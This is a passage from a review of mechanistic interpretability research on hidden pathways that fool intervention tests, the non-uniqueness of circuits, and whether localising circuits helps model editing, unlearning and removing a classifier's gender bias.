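Distance at the site of the intervention fails partly because it does not depend on how later layers respond. It is high for a large change that has no effect on those layers and low for a small change that triggers a hidden pathway. On the pronoun task, wrong-route successes were closer to natural activations than genuine successes were in every model. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can decide the answer through the planted pathways, whereas a genuine success often requires a larger one.

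This problem affects checks already in use. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, marks a patch as pernicious if its Mahalanobis distance exceeds 2 and its effect is at least 10% of the original difference. Successful patches usually have large effects, so among them the label depends mostly on the distance. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) defends its interventions by showing that they moved activations about equally far at two positions but changed the model's stated confidence mainly at one. This is good evidence against general disruption, but it does not exclude a hidden pathway that responds only at that position.

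### Testing what happens downstream

Liu and Chen's own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), measures how much of the decision depends on unusual activity after the intervention. It works as follows:

1. Record the range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Repeat the intervention, forcing every later neuron to stay within its range.
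3. Measure how much of the preference for the answer disappears.

If $LD$ is the logit difference after the intervention and $LD_{\text{clamped}}$ is the difference with the neurons restricted, then

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \text{sign}(LD)\,(LD - LD_{\text{clamped}})\right)}{\text{median natural } |LD|}$$

Suppose the median logit difference on natural prompts is 3, and an intervention produces a difference of 4 that falls to 1 when the neurons are restricted. HPC is then (4 − 1)/3 = 1, which means that unusual activity contributed a preference as large as the model's preference on a typical prompt. Divergence that has no effect on later neurons gives an HPC of 0.

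The high scores for the first three types of pathway are partly guaranteed by the design, because those pathways push individual neurons outside their natural ranges. For the silent type, restricting the planted units to their natural range means setting them to zero, which is almost the same as switching them off. Liu and Chen treat these results as a sanity check and the in-range pathways as the real challenge.

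On in-range pathways, the basic test scored 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models. The improved version first moves each layer's activations to the nearest natural pattern, which can remove unusual combinations. It scored 0.73–0.85 in both Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen. On pronouns, it scored only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen, where no detector was reliably better than guessing.

The scores are also somewhat unstable. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the number of successes by the wrong route fell from 246 to 66, and the basic test's score fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

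### Searches find the planted routes

When DAS was trained with planted silent, hijack or distributed pathways present, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. On the agreement task, where the models' own signal was stronger, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen.

Liu and Chen also trained a version of DAS that could not use the direction found in the unmodified model or the 32 directions along which activations vary most. If the genuine signal lies within the excluded subspace, any success must come from elsewhere. On pronouns in GPT-2, the restricted search still succeeded on 12–26% of examples with these three pathway types, always through the planted pathways. All these interventions took place in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues had recommended as safer than the MLP blocks, so choosing that location does not by itself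 prevent the problem.

Penalising unnatural activity in later layers helped in GPT-2. On pronouns, the penalty cut the share of DAS successes that relied on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not fix the restricted search, whose remaining successes still relied on planted pathways at least 92% of the time.

### Evidence from unmodified models

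These experiments show that searches use hidden pathways when they are available, but they don't show how often trained models contain such pathways. Liu and Chen therefore applied their test to the original models and added IOI as a third task for every model except Pythia 1.4B. They considered a success suspect if its HPC was above 1.

At most 0.8% of successes from full patches, average differences and unrestricted DAS were suspect in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen. In Pythia 6.9B, even the restricted search produced no suspect successes when Liu and Chen excluded only the main direction of variation and the one DAS had found. It succeeded on 24–33% of examples, for a total of 2,232 successes across the three tasks. The most likely explanation is that the genuine signal extends beyond the excluded directions, as Wu and colleagues' view would suggest.

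Qwen was the exception. On agreement, about 30% of the restricted search's successes were suspect, whether Liu and Chen excluded one main direction (49 of 154) or four (47 of 155). On pronouns, the share was 12–14%. All of these suspect successes occurred at the final token in one layer, where only 2 of unrestricted DAS's 808 successes were suspect.

The 30% is a share of successes, and the restricted search succeeded on only about 6% of the agreement examples. The suspect cases also may not have used a hidden pathway. They involved normally active neurons that went outside their usual range, and restricting those neurons can make later layers react in ways that exaggerate the loss. Still, the pattern resembles the one that planted pathways produced.

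The low numbers elsewhere are evidence only against pathways that the test can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of wrong-route successes from the first three types of pathway but at most 2.6% of those from in-range pathways. The test also examines only MLP neurons at the final token, so it can miss a route through attention or another position.

### Which claims are at risk

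The results mainly cast doubt on claims that a model represents something along a particular direction when the evidence is that patching that direction produced the right answer. A high success rate is weak evidence if a search picked the direction to maximise that rate. More flexible searches make the problem worse. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) question whether a good fit is evidence at all when the map from activations to an algorithm can be arbitrarily complex.

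Plain ablation or patching of whole components is less likely to give the right answer by an unnatural route, for two reasons. First, nobody trains the replacement to produce a particular answer, so training cannot steer it towards hidden pathways. Second, patching a whole component gives it a value it had on another input, so disconnected and dormant activity change together, as they do naturally. This is why patching $h_1$ and $h_2$ as whole units doesn't change the toy network's output, although patching a direction across them does. Zero and mean ablation lack this second advantage, because a component may never output zero or its average.

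Even so, patching one component leaves the others on the original input, so each value may be natural while the combination is not, as with the two coordinates in Grant and colleagues' circle. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the resulting interaction is at most the product of how much the new input changes the patched component, how much it changes the activity that bypasses that component, and how sharply the later computation curves. Using similar prompts therefore reduces the risk when patching whole components too.

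Most circuit studies lie between these extremes. Yao and colleagues set 18 neurons and one attention head to values from a real sentence, without training those values to change the verb. Methods that train a mask over a model's edges optimise for the right output, but they choose from a fixed list of edges instead of from every possible direction. A mask could still favour edges whose combined ablation makes the model reach that output by an unusual route. Liu and Chen did not test such methods, so how often this happens is unknown.

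## Many different circuits can pass the same tests

More than one circuit can pass the tests of necessity and sufficiency. In the toy network, {A, C} and {B, C} both pass for task 1, and the scores give no reason to prefer either. If two explanations of how a model works conflict and both pass, the tests do not show which one is right.

Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability. Suppose we want to estimate $a$ and $b$ in the model

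$$y = (a + b)\,x$$

Measurements of $x$ and $y$ determine the sum $a + b$, but $a = 1$ and $b = 4$ fit as well as $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, and more data would not distinguish between them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to neural networks. Explanations are identifiable under a set of criteria if only one explanation satisfies all of them.

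Two different explanations of a model can both be true, for example when one describes its attention heads and the other its neurons. Méloux and colleagues therefore call two explanations incompatible only if they explain the same behaviour at the same level of simplification, but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

### Every explanation of XOR

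Méloux and colleagues trained a very small network to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could run every possible circuit on its own. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

They then asked which logic gates the neurons in each circuit could represent. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations, for a total of 45,543. A diagram in the paper gives a count of only 25 without explaining the difference, but even 25 would be too many to identify the algorithm.

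A simpler network shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. It has inputs $p$ and $q$ and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = p + q \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ 2(p + q) - 1) \qquad y = 3h_1 - 2h_2$$

| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Each hidden unit has a low, a middle and a high value. The unit is an OR gate if we count the middle value as 1, and an AND gate if we count it as 0. XOR means "OR but not AND", so we can say $h_1$ computes OR and $h_2$ computes AND, or the reverse. Both accounts give the right output for every input.

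An intervention can tell them apart. Suppose both inputs are 0, but we set $h_1$ to 2, the value it has when both inputs are 1. The output is then 6, which counts as 1 if we treat anything above 0.5 as 1. We would expect this if $h_1$ is the OR gate, whereas the output should have stayed at 0 if it were the AND gate.

However, interventions left more than one explanation of the trained network. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for XOR. One computes "OR but not AND", and the other checks whether the first input is on without the second, or the second without the first. They looked for groups of neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps, swapped those groups' activations between inputs, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

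The number of circuit interpretations grew quickly with the size of the network, from a median of 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

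These counts are probably higher than the number of distinct explanations. The researchers tested each circuit for sufficiency but not necessity, and a perfect circuit still passes if it gains a neuron that never changes the answer. Some of the 85 circuits may therefore be larger versions of others. Preferring the smallest circuit would remove such duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues report that it still left more than one explanation. It also gives no basis for choosing between the two algorithms, which compute the answer in different steps.

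### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Tests that compare a network with an algorithm need a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's steps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves, under five assumptions, that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task.

Two of the assumptions explain why. Every layer must preserve all the information in the input, and every layer must have some pattern of activations that would produce each possible output. A complex enough map can then recover the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and select activations that produce it, so the map itself performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

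The paper demonstrates this on IOI with an algorithm whose only intermediate step is determining the order of the names. With a non-linear map, swapping activations produced the predicted answer 100% of the time in Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test more informative, but it assumes that models store the relevant information linearly, which may not always be true.

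The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that researchers could learn it from limited data. In the IOI experiment, researchers did learn such maps, and the maps worked on examples held back from training. An ordinary circuit search has much less freedom, because it can select which parts of a model to keep but cannot transform their activations. The result is therefore a stronger objection to matching a network with an algorithm than to selecting which of its edges belong to a circuit.

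### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether language models also have many circuits for one behaviour. They used a copying task in which the model reads five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again. The model should then continue with the target word. The words are random, so only their order matters.

Bayat Makou and colleagues grouped the words into four bands by their frequency in the models' training data. They used each band as one condition and a mix of all four as a fifth. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

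The circuits did well on both standard tests. Removing a circuit's edges reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six. In the four larger models, every circuit run alone kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. The table gives the Jaccard index for the overlap between circuits' edges, and the circuits' accuracy on words from different bands.

| Model | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
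|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

In Pythia 1.4B, circuits from different word-frequency bands shared little more than a third of their combined edges but worked almost as well on each other's words as on their own. Circuits from separate runs on the same band overlapped only slightly more, so most of the structural variation has little to do with word frequency. When several routes through a model can perform the same task, small differences between samples can change which edges ACDC removes.

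The circuits in Pythia 1.4B are not fully interchangeable, and the average accuracies obscure one substantial difference. Circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on more common words, but circuits found with more common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words contained more edges. The difference did not recur when they repeated the main comparisons on subject-verb agreement.

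The researchers also swapped the residual stream at the final word between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped activations at least 94% of the time, whether or not the bands matched. The swap worked best in or near the last layers, where the answer may already be almost fully computed. The result is therefore good evidence that the models represent the answer in the same form for common and rare words, but weaker evidence that they compute it in the same way.

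### Would the tests detect a real difference?

Failing to find separate mechanisms is weak evidence that none exist if the tests could not have detected them. As a check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers with two separate rules, copying from the prompt and answering from a memorised table. Circuits scored 99.9% on the rule they came from but 57.7% on the other. The average edge overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. The tests can therefore detect a clear separation, at least in a small model built to have one.

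The comparison between bands might miss a small advantage for a circuit on its own band. It had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3–2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers found a statistically significant advantage of 1.6–2.9 points in all five models, but they attribute it to resample ablation because it was not significant when they replaced activations with zeros or averages.

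The case for this explanation is weak. Zero ablation reduced the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, which left almost no performance to compare. Mean ablation gave a larger estimated advantage in these models, 4.8–6.9 points, but it was not statistically significant. Some specialisation for word frequency is therefore still possible, but it would be small compared with the separation in the two-rule transformers. The tests also combined all token positions, so they could miss circuits that use the same edges at different points in the prompt.

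### Scoring edges or whole components

The scoring method can make a circuit look more complete than it is. Suppose an attention head has edges to 50 later components, and a search keeps only one of those edges. Edge-level scoring preserves that edge and ablates the other 49. Source-level scoring preserves all 50 because the head is the source of at least one selected edge, so it tests a larger circuit than the one the search found.

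Bayat Makou and colleagues compared edge-level and source-level scoring on the core of edges that appeared in all five conditions. In Pythia 1.4B, source-level scoring inflated the core's accuracy by 85 percentage points, from about 12% to 97%. The inflation was smallest in Pythia 70M, at 22 points.

These figures are for the shared core only. In the four larger models, the complete circuits already averaged 88–96% with edge-level scoring, so source-level scoring could not have raised their accuracy much. But a researcher who scored only the core at source level would conclude that it was almost the whole mechanism, and would not notice that it needs further edges, which differ from run to run.

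Source-level scoring is acceptable when the proposed circuit consists of whole components, such as the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. It becomes a problem when researchers report a small set of edges but support it with a score that also depends on edges they left out.

### Changing the wording

Changing the form of a prompt makes a larger difference than changing the frequency of its words. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts. The prompts came from several templates, and the circuits formed two groups according to template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups.

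Wu and colleagues conclude that there may be no comprehensive circuit for a task, since people can phrase it in unlimited ways. They think using one algorithm for all phrasings would be more efficient, and tested whether models trained to have few non-zero weights do this. In these sparse models, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks. The extra overlap is therefore not clear evidence of a single algorithm.

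Low overlap alone does not show that a model uses different mechanisms for the templates either, as the copying circuits demonstrate. A better test is whether the circuit for one version of a task works on another. Rai and colleagues ran this test on four tasks with 32 versions in total, such as IOI with three people instead of two. They compared pairs of versions in up to three models and counted a transfer as a failure if faithfulness dropped by more than chance variation would explain.

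| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The totals mostly reflect entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for naming the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that question but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. But every circuit transferred on sequence completion. Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task is a form of sequence completion, so the two studies' results agree on that type of task.

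When only one circuit transfers, its mechanism may include the other's, or the two may share some parts. The seven pairs where neither circuit transfers are the best evidence of different mechanisms within a task. Edge overlap predicted these outcomes poorly, with a median of 0.54 when both circuits transferred, 0.55 when one did and 0.45 when neither did.

Rai and colleagues propose data-driven circuit discovery, which groups the examples before searching for circuits. Their implementation scores every edge on each example, clusters examples with similar scores, and finds one circuit per cluster. It completely separated examples of different tasks. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, at least 87% of the examples fell into clusters dominated by one version, compared with 50% for random groups. But the researchers had given the algorithm the number of versions, and for the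 other pairs the clusters were not consistently better than random groups.

Circuits with the same components can also work differently. When Franco and colleagues studied IOI in several languages, the same components recurred, but the signals between them were often specific to a language.

A well-studied circuit may not explain the model's behaviour when the prompt changes. The procedure Wang and colleagues described for IOI gives no answer when both names occur twice, yet GPT-2 small still usually preferred the right name. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) therefore examines how the circuit itself behaves when a prompt mentions the recipient more than once. Bayat Makou and colleagues also cite uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), who showed that the IOI circuit can fail systematically on some inputs, including harmless ones.

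A very poor score on a single prompt may not indicate a failure, however. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as

$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|$$

where $Q$ is how much the output changes between the corrupted and the clean prompt. If $Q$ is 0.01 for the model and 0.05 for the circuit, $U$ is 4, although the two differ by only 0.04. One prompt in their experiments had a score of about 80 at some circuit sizes. They found that the extreme scores usually came from prompts on which the full model's output barely changed, so the formula divided by a number close to zero.

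### Changing only the sample

Circuits also change when researchers keep the wording but draw a new sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the circuit search on 100 resampled versions of each dataset. The resulting circuits had an average edge overlap of 0.56 across three models and three tasks. When they paraphrased the prompts instead, the overlap was 0.80.

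This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that wording matters a great deal, but the averages cover different tasks because the researchers did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. Agreement was the task on which Wu and colleagues found two groups with almost no overlap.

Many of the circuits in the resampling study matched the model too poorly to count as rival explanations. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, the IOI circuits contained only 3–12 edges and disagreed with the full model on 69–82% of prompts. Variation among circuits like these shows that the search is unreliable, not that many circuits are sufficient. Méloux and colleagues similarly distinguish instability caused by small samples or rough estimates, which better methods could reduce, from a lack of identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data.

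Some of the variation comes from the model itself. When the researchers measured each edge's effect in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With plain gradient estimates, it was often larger than the mean.

Better estimates can reduce this part of the problem. EAP-IG gives every step from the corrupted to the clean input equal weight. Wu and colleagues instead weight each step by how much the activation changes during it:

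$$\text{EAP-IG} = \frac{a_K - a_0}{K} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{conductance} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

Here $a_k$ is the activation at step $k$, $g_k$ is the gradient and $K$ is the number of steps. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and then stays at 1, while the gradient is 2 in the first step and 0 in the second. The change in activation raises the output by 2, which matches the conductance score, but EAP-IG gives a score of 1. In experiments on four models, circuits selected by conductance overlapped across samples at least as much as those selected by EAP-IG, and often more, and were no less faithful.

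### Is there one circuit to find?

This variation may mean that circuits are products of the search and do not correspond to anything definite in the model. It may also mean that the model performs one computation, which many different subgraphs describe well enough to pass the tests.

The toy network shows how the second interpretation could be true. A and B are both active, and either is enough, so it makes no sense to ask which one really produces the output. {A, C} and {B, C} each describe {A, B, C} incompletely. The copying circuits probably resemble this case, since the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recover nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in the four larger models. Bayat Makou and colleagues are more cautious about the cause. Their results show that the search is unstable and that different subgraphs can do the same job, but not that the model contains several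 independent pathways.

Combining circuits is less helpful when they fail on each other's prompts. Rai and colleagues mixed addition with entity binding and found a faithful circuit that concealed two mechanisms, and the same could happen with two versions of one task. Each circuit may be real for its own prompts, but it would be a mistake to call either one the circuit for the whole task. The two algorithms for XOR are also hard to combine, because they describe the intermediate steps differently.

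Testing each circuit on the other's prompts is therefore more informative than comparing their edges. Sun found that stable circuits predict better generalisation, but did not check whether circuits with different edges also functioned differently, so that finding does not replace this test. Success on the other's prompts is not conclusive, because a large circuit can contain both mechanisms.

Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique if it lets us predict or control behaviour. For example, physicists can describe the same system with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics. The two posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, so physicists can choose whichever is more convenient.

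The comparison holds only if the rival explanations also agree about the effect of the intervention we plan to make. {A, C} and {B, C} both reproduce task 1, but if {A, C} is the whole mechanism, ablating A should stop the task, and if {B, C} is, ablating A should have no effect. Wu and colleagues report a similar problem with a real model. They tried to use a circuit found on one sentence to make the model favour plural verbs on another, but it favoured singular verbs instead. A researcher who wants to control a model doesn't need a unique explanation, but does need to test the intended intervention on the kinds of prompts where they will use it.

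## Whether locating a circuit shows where to intervene

Researchers who hope to control models with circuits infer that, because a circuit causes a behaviour, changing the circuit will change that behaviour, leave other behaviour mostly unchanged, and work on new inputs. An ordinary ablation test supports only the first of these three claims, and only for the ablation and prompts tested. Li and Subramani, whose component circuits were not specific to a task, warn that both model editing and safety interventions often assume that circuits are separable.

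A location is also a useful guide only if intervening there works better than intervening elsewhere. Researchers can test this by comparing it with intervening at a random location or on the whole model. Most such comparisons come from studies of model editing, which changes a fact that a model states, or unlearning, which removes knowledge from it. Both usually change the model's weights permanently, whereas ablation overwrites activations during a run. Most of these studies also locate layers, heads or neurons instead of complete circuits, so they test whether locating a component shows where to intervene more directly than they test any circuit.

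### Locating and editing facts

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this step on facts, locating each one with causal tracing, a form of denoising. For example, a model that reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations of a few neighbouring MLP blocks at one token and measure the share of the lost probability that returns, which is called the tracing effect.

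Hase and colleagues edited facts with ROME, which changes one weight matrix in one MLP block so that the model gives a new answer when prompted with the subject. ROME's developers had chosen which layer to edit using tracing results averaged across facts. Hase and colleagues compared tracing with editing for each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, recalled correctly. They measured success by how far the edit raised the probability of a new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

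If the layers that store a fact were the best ones to edit, editing success would increase with the causal tracing effect at the edited layer. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

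The 94.7% probably reflects little more than the last layer being a bad place to edit. ROME's average success was above 96% at all the other layers tested, which also left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little with other measures of success, another model and other editing methods, including fine-tuning, and when the goal was to erase or strengthen a fact. Across five goals and four editing methods, the tracing effect never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. The relationship was strongest when the edit had to produce the right answer from the same noisy input that tracing uses, a goal with little practical value.

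An edit can work at a layer that doesn't store the fact, because the residual stream sums the outputs of the layers. If layers 15 to 17 add 4 to the logit of "Paris", and an edit at layer 6 leads the model to add 7 to the logit of "Rome", the model answers "Rome" even though the layers that supply "Paris" work as before. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so. They conclude that where a model carries information and where an edit works best are separate questions.

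### Side effects that the usual test missed

An edit to a single matrix can have wide effects, because every later layer receives the result. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. After an edit with the ROME method changed GPT-2 Medium's answer for the Louvre's location to Rome, mentioning the Louvre before "Obama was born in" made the model complete the sentence with "Rome".

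The usual test for side effects checks whether related facts stay the same. If an edit changes the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, the model should still output French as Montesquieu's. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues made the test harder by placing the edited statement, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", before the question about Montesquieu. The table shows how often GPT-J still assigned a higher probability to the true answer than to the edited one.

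| Version of GPT-J | Usual test | With the edited statement first |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% |
| Fine-tuned at one layer | 79% | 54% |
| Edited with ROME | 79% | 33% |
| Edited with MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers | 82% | 40% |

The extra sentence also misleads the unedited model, so the edits do not account for the whole drop. But the gap between ROME and the unedited model grows from 4 points to 30, and the gap for MEMIT grows from 1 to 23. Fine-tuning has fewer side effects, with a gap of 9 points on the harder test, but it transfers less well to rephrased versions of the edited fact. An intervention can therefore be good at preserving other behaviour but poor at generalising to new inputs, or the reverse.

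### Unlearning in the right place and the wrong one

These results could mean either that location is unimportant or that causal tracing finds the wrong places. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) separated the two possibilities by planting knowledge at a location they chose.

They first compared three existing localisation methods with random selection. The models had learned 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors and had to forget 10% of them. Unlearning could change only 10% of the value vectors, the weights through which each MLP neuron writes to the residual stream. The score was the area under a curve that plots forgetting against retention as unlearning proceeds, so a higher score means a better trade-off. Random selection scored higher than all three methods in both models, with 0.529 against 0.491–0.525 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.582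 against 0.508–0.542 in OLMo 2 7B.

For the controlled test, they trained each model on the knowledge to keep, updating all its weights. They then taught it the knowledge to forget, updating only a random 10% of the value vectors, and ran unlearning on either those vectors or a different random 10%. Targeting the vectors that had been updated made no significant difference in any of 16 comparisons, which covered four unlearning methods, two models and two scores. Five random seeds per comparison may be too few to detect a small benefit, but the average differences in the trade-off score were also small, at most 0.018.

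In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion with a similar design. They taught 1- and 7-billion-parameter models the personal details of invented people, such as email addresses. They divided the people into six groups and stored each group's details in its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Unlearning then had to remove three groups' details and preserve the rest.

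This made it possible to check whether unlearning changed the weights that stored the details. The precision score is the chance that a randomly chosen one of these weights shows more sign of targeted change than a randomly chosen other weight. Three existing methods scored 0.500–0.516 in the smaller model, hardly better than guessing. A method restricted to the weights that stored the details scored about 0.915.

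The informed method also erased more. After unlearning with SimNPO, the best existing method, the smaller model reproduced 17.7% of the email-address tokens it was supposed to forget, compared with 1.6% after the informed method. With both methods, the model perfectly reproduced the details it was supposed to keep. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on other people's details, fewer of the forgotten email addresses resurfaced after informed unlearning than after SimNPO, but the two methods resisted this attack equally well for phone and licence numbers.

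The advantage may not come from location, because the informed method also trained towards a different objective from SimNPO's. Boglioni and colleagues did not use Lee and colleagues' control, which here would mean applying the informed method's objective to an equally large random set of weights. Boglioni and colleagues also stored the details to forget and the details to keep in different weights, whereas in Lee and colleagues' experiment the knowledge to keep had already shaped every weight, so even the exact region where the unwanted knowledge was planted was not specific to it.

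*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compares different models using the same data and unlearning algorithms. Models with more disentangled representations, in which different pieces of knowledge share less structure, had better trade-offs between forgetting and retention under all three algorithms tested. So a better search for circuits cannot remove side effects that come from how the model organises its knowledge.

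Changing how models learn might make their circuits easier to target. Boglioni and colleagues suggest confining sensitive data to particular parameters or modules during training. Another approach is to train weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero, so each unit has few connections and circuits should be easier to separate. But Wu, Tonin and Cevher found greater overlap between tasks in their sparse models, which suggests that this does not always work.

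### Looking up a fact and reading it out

Knowing which step a part of the model performs may help more than knowing where training stored something. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) compares two ways of choosing which parts to edit. The first, which the paper calls output tracing, ranks parts by their effect on the answer. It includes causal tracing and attribution patching, which is closely related to the methods that find circuits. The second looks for the MLP layers that retrieve the fact.

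For facts about which sport an athlete plays, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the sport from the model's activations, and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. They then fine-tuned only the chosen parts of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, giving 16 or 64 athletes a new sport. Both approaches could change the same number of weights.

Edits to the lookup layers transferred better to multiple-choice questions, producing the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than the other localised edits. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits based on output tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Edits based on output tracing often did no better than updating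 the whole model.

Guo and colleagues explain that output tracing tends to pick out the parts that extract the fact from the residual stream and turn it into an answer, because these affect the output most directly. Changing them blocks one route to the answer but leaves the fact in place, so the model can still retrieve it when asked a different kind of question. In support of this, probes could still recover the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers after such edits. A part can therefore be necessary on the test prompts and still be a poor target for an intervention that has to hold on new inputs.

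The advantage did not appear in every task. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player to golf, most ways of choosing which parts to edit did about equally well. The relearning test was informative only for edits to individual athletes, because in the other tasks the models relearned the facts too easily or hardly at all.

These results are consistent with the finding of Lee and colleagues, who scattered the planted knowledge across random neurons, so its location did not correspond to any step in the model's processing. Guo and colleagues instead chose layers that performed a step needed to answer several kinds of question.

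*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) also supports targeting the source of knowledge. It identifies "concept vectors", parameter vectors that each encode a concrete concept, in two language models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use. Directly ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

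### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used a circuit to fix a classifier without examples that showed what was wrong with it. The classifier identified people as professors or nurses from short biographies. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it could get every answer right by detecting gender.

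They built classifiers on two language models, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, and applied a method called SHIFT:

1. Find the circuit of sparse autoencoder features behind the classifier's accuracy on the training data.
2. Have a person inspect each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the profession.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier's final layer on the same biased data.

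The person judged 55 of the 67 features in the Pythia circuit irrelevant, and 43 of the 46 in the Gemma circuit. Marks and colleagues then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, "gender" is how often the classifier's answer matched the professor's or nurse's gender, so 50% is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

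| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 50.1% | 86.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
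| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 80.8% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| Neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 84.3% | 5.6% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

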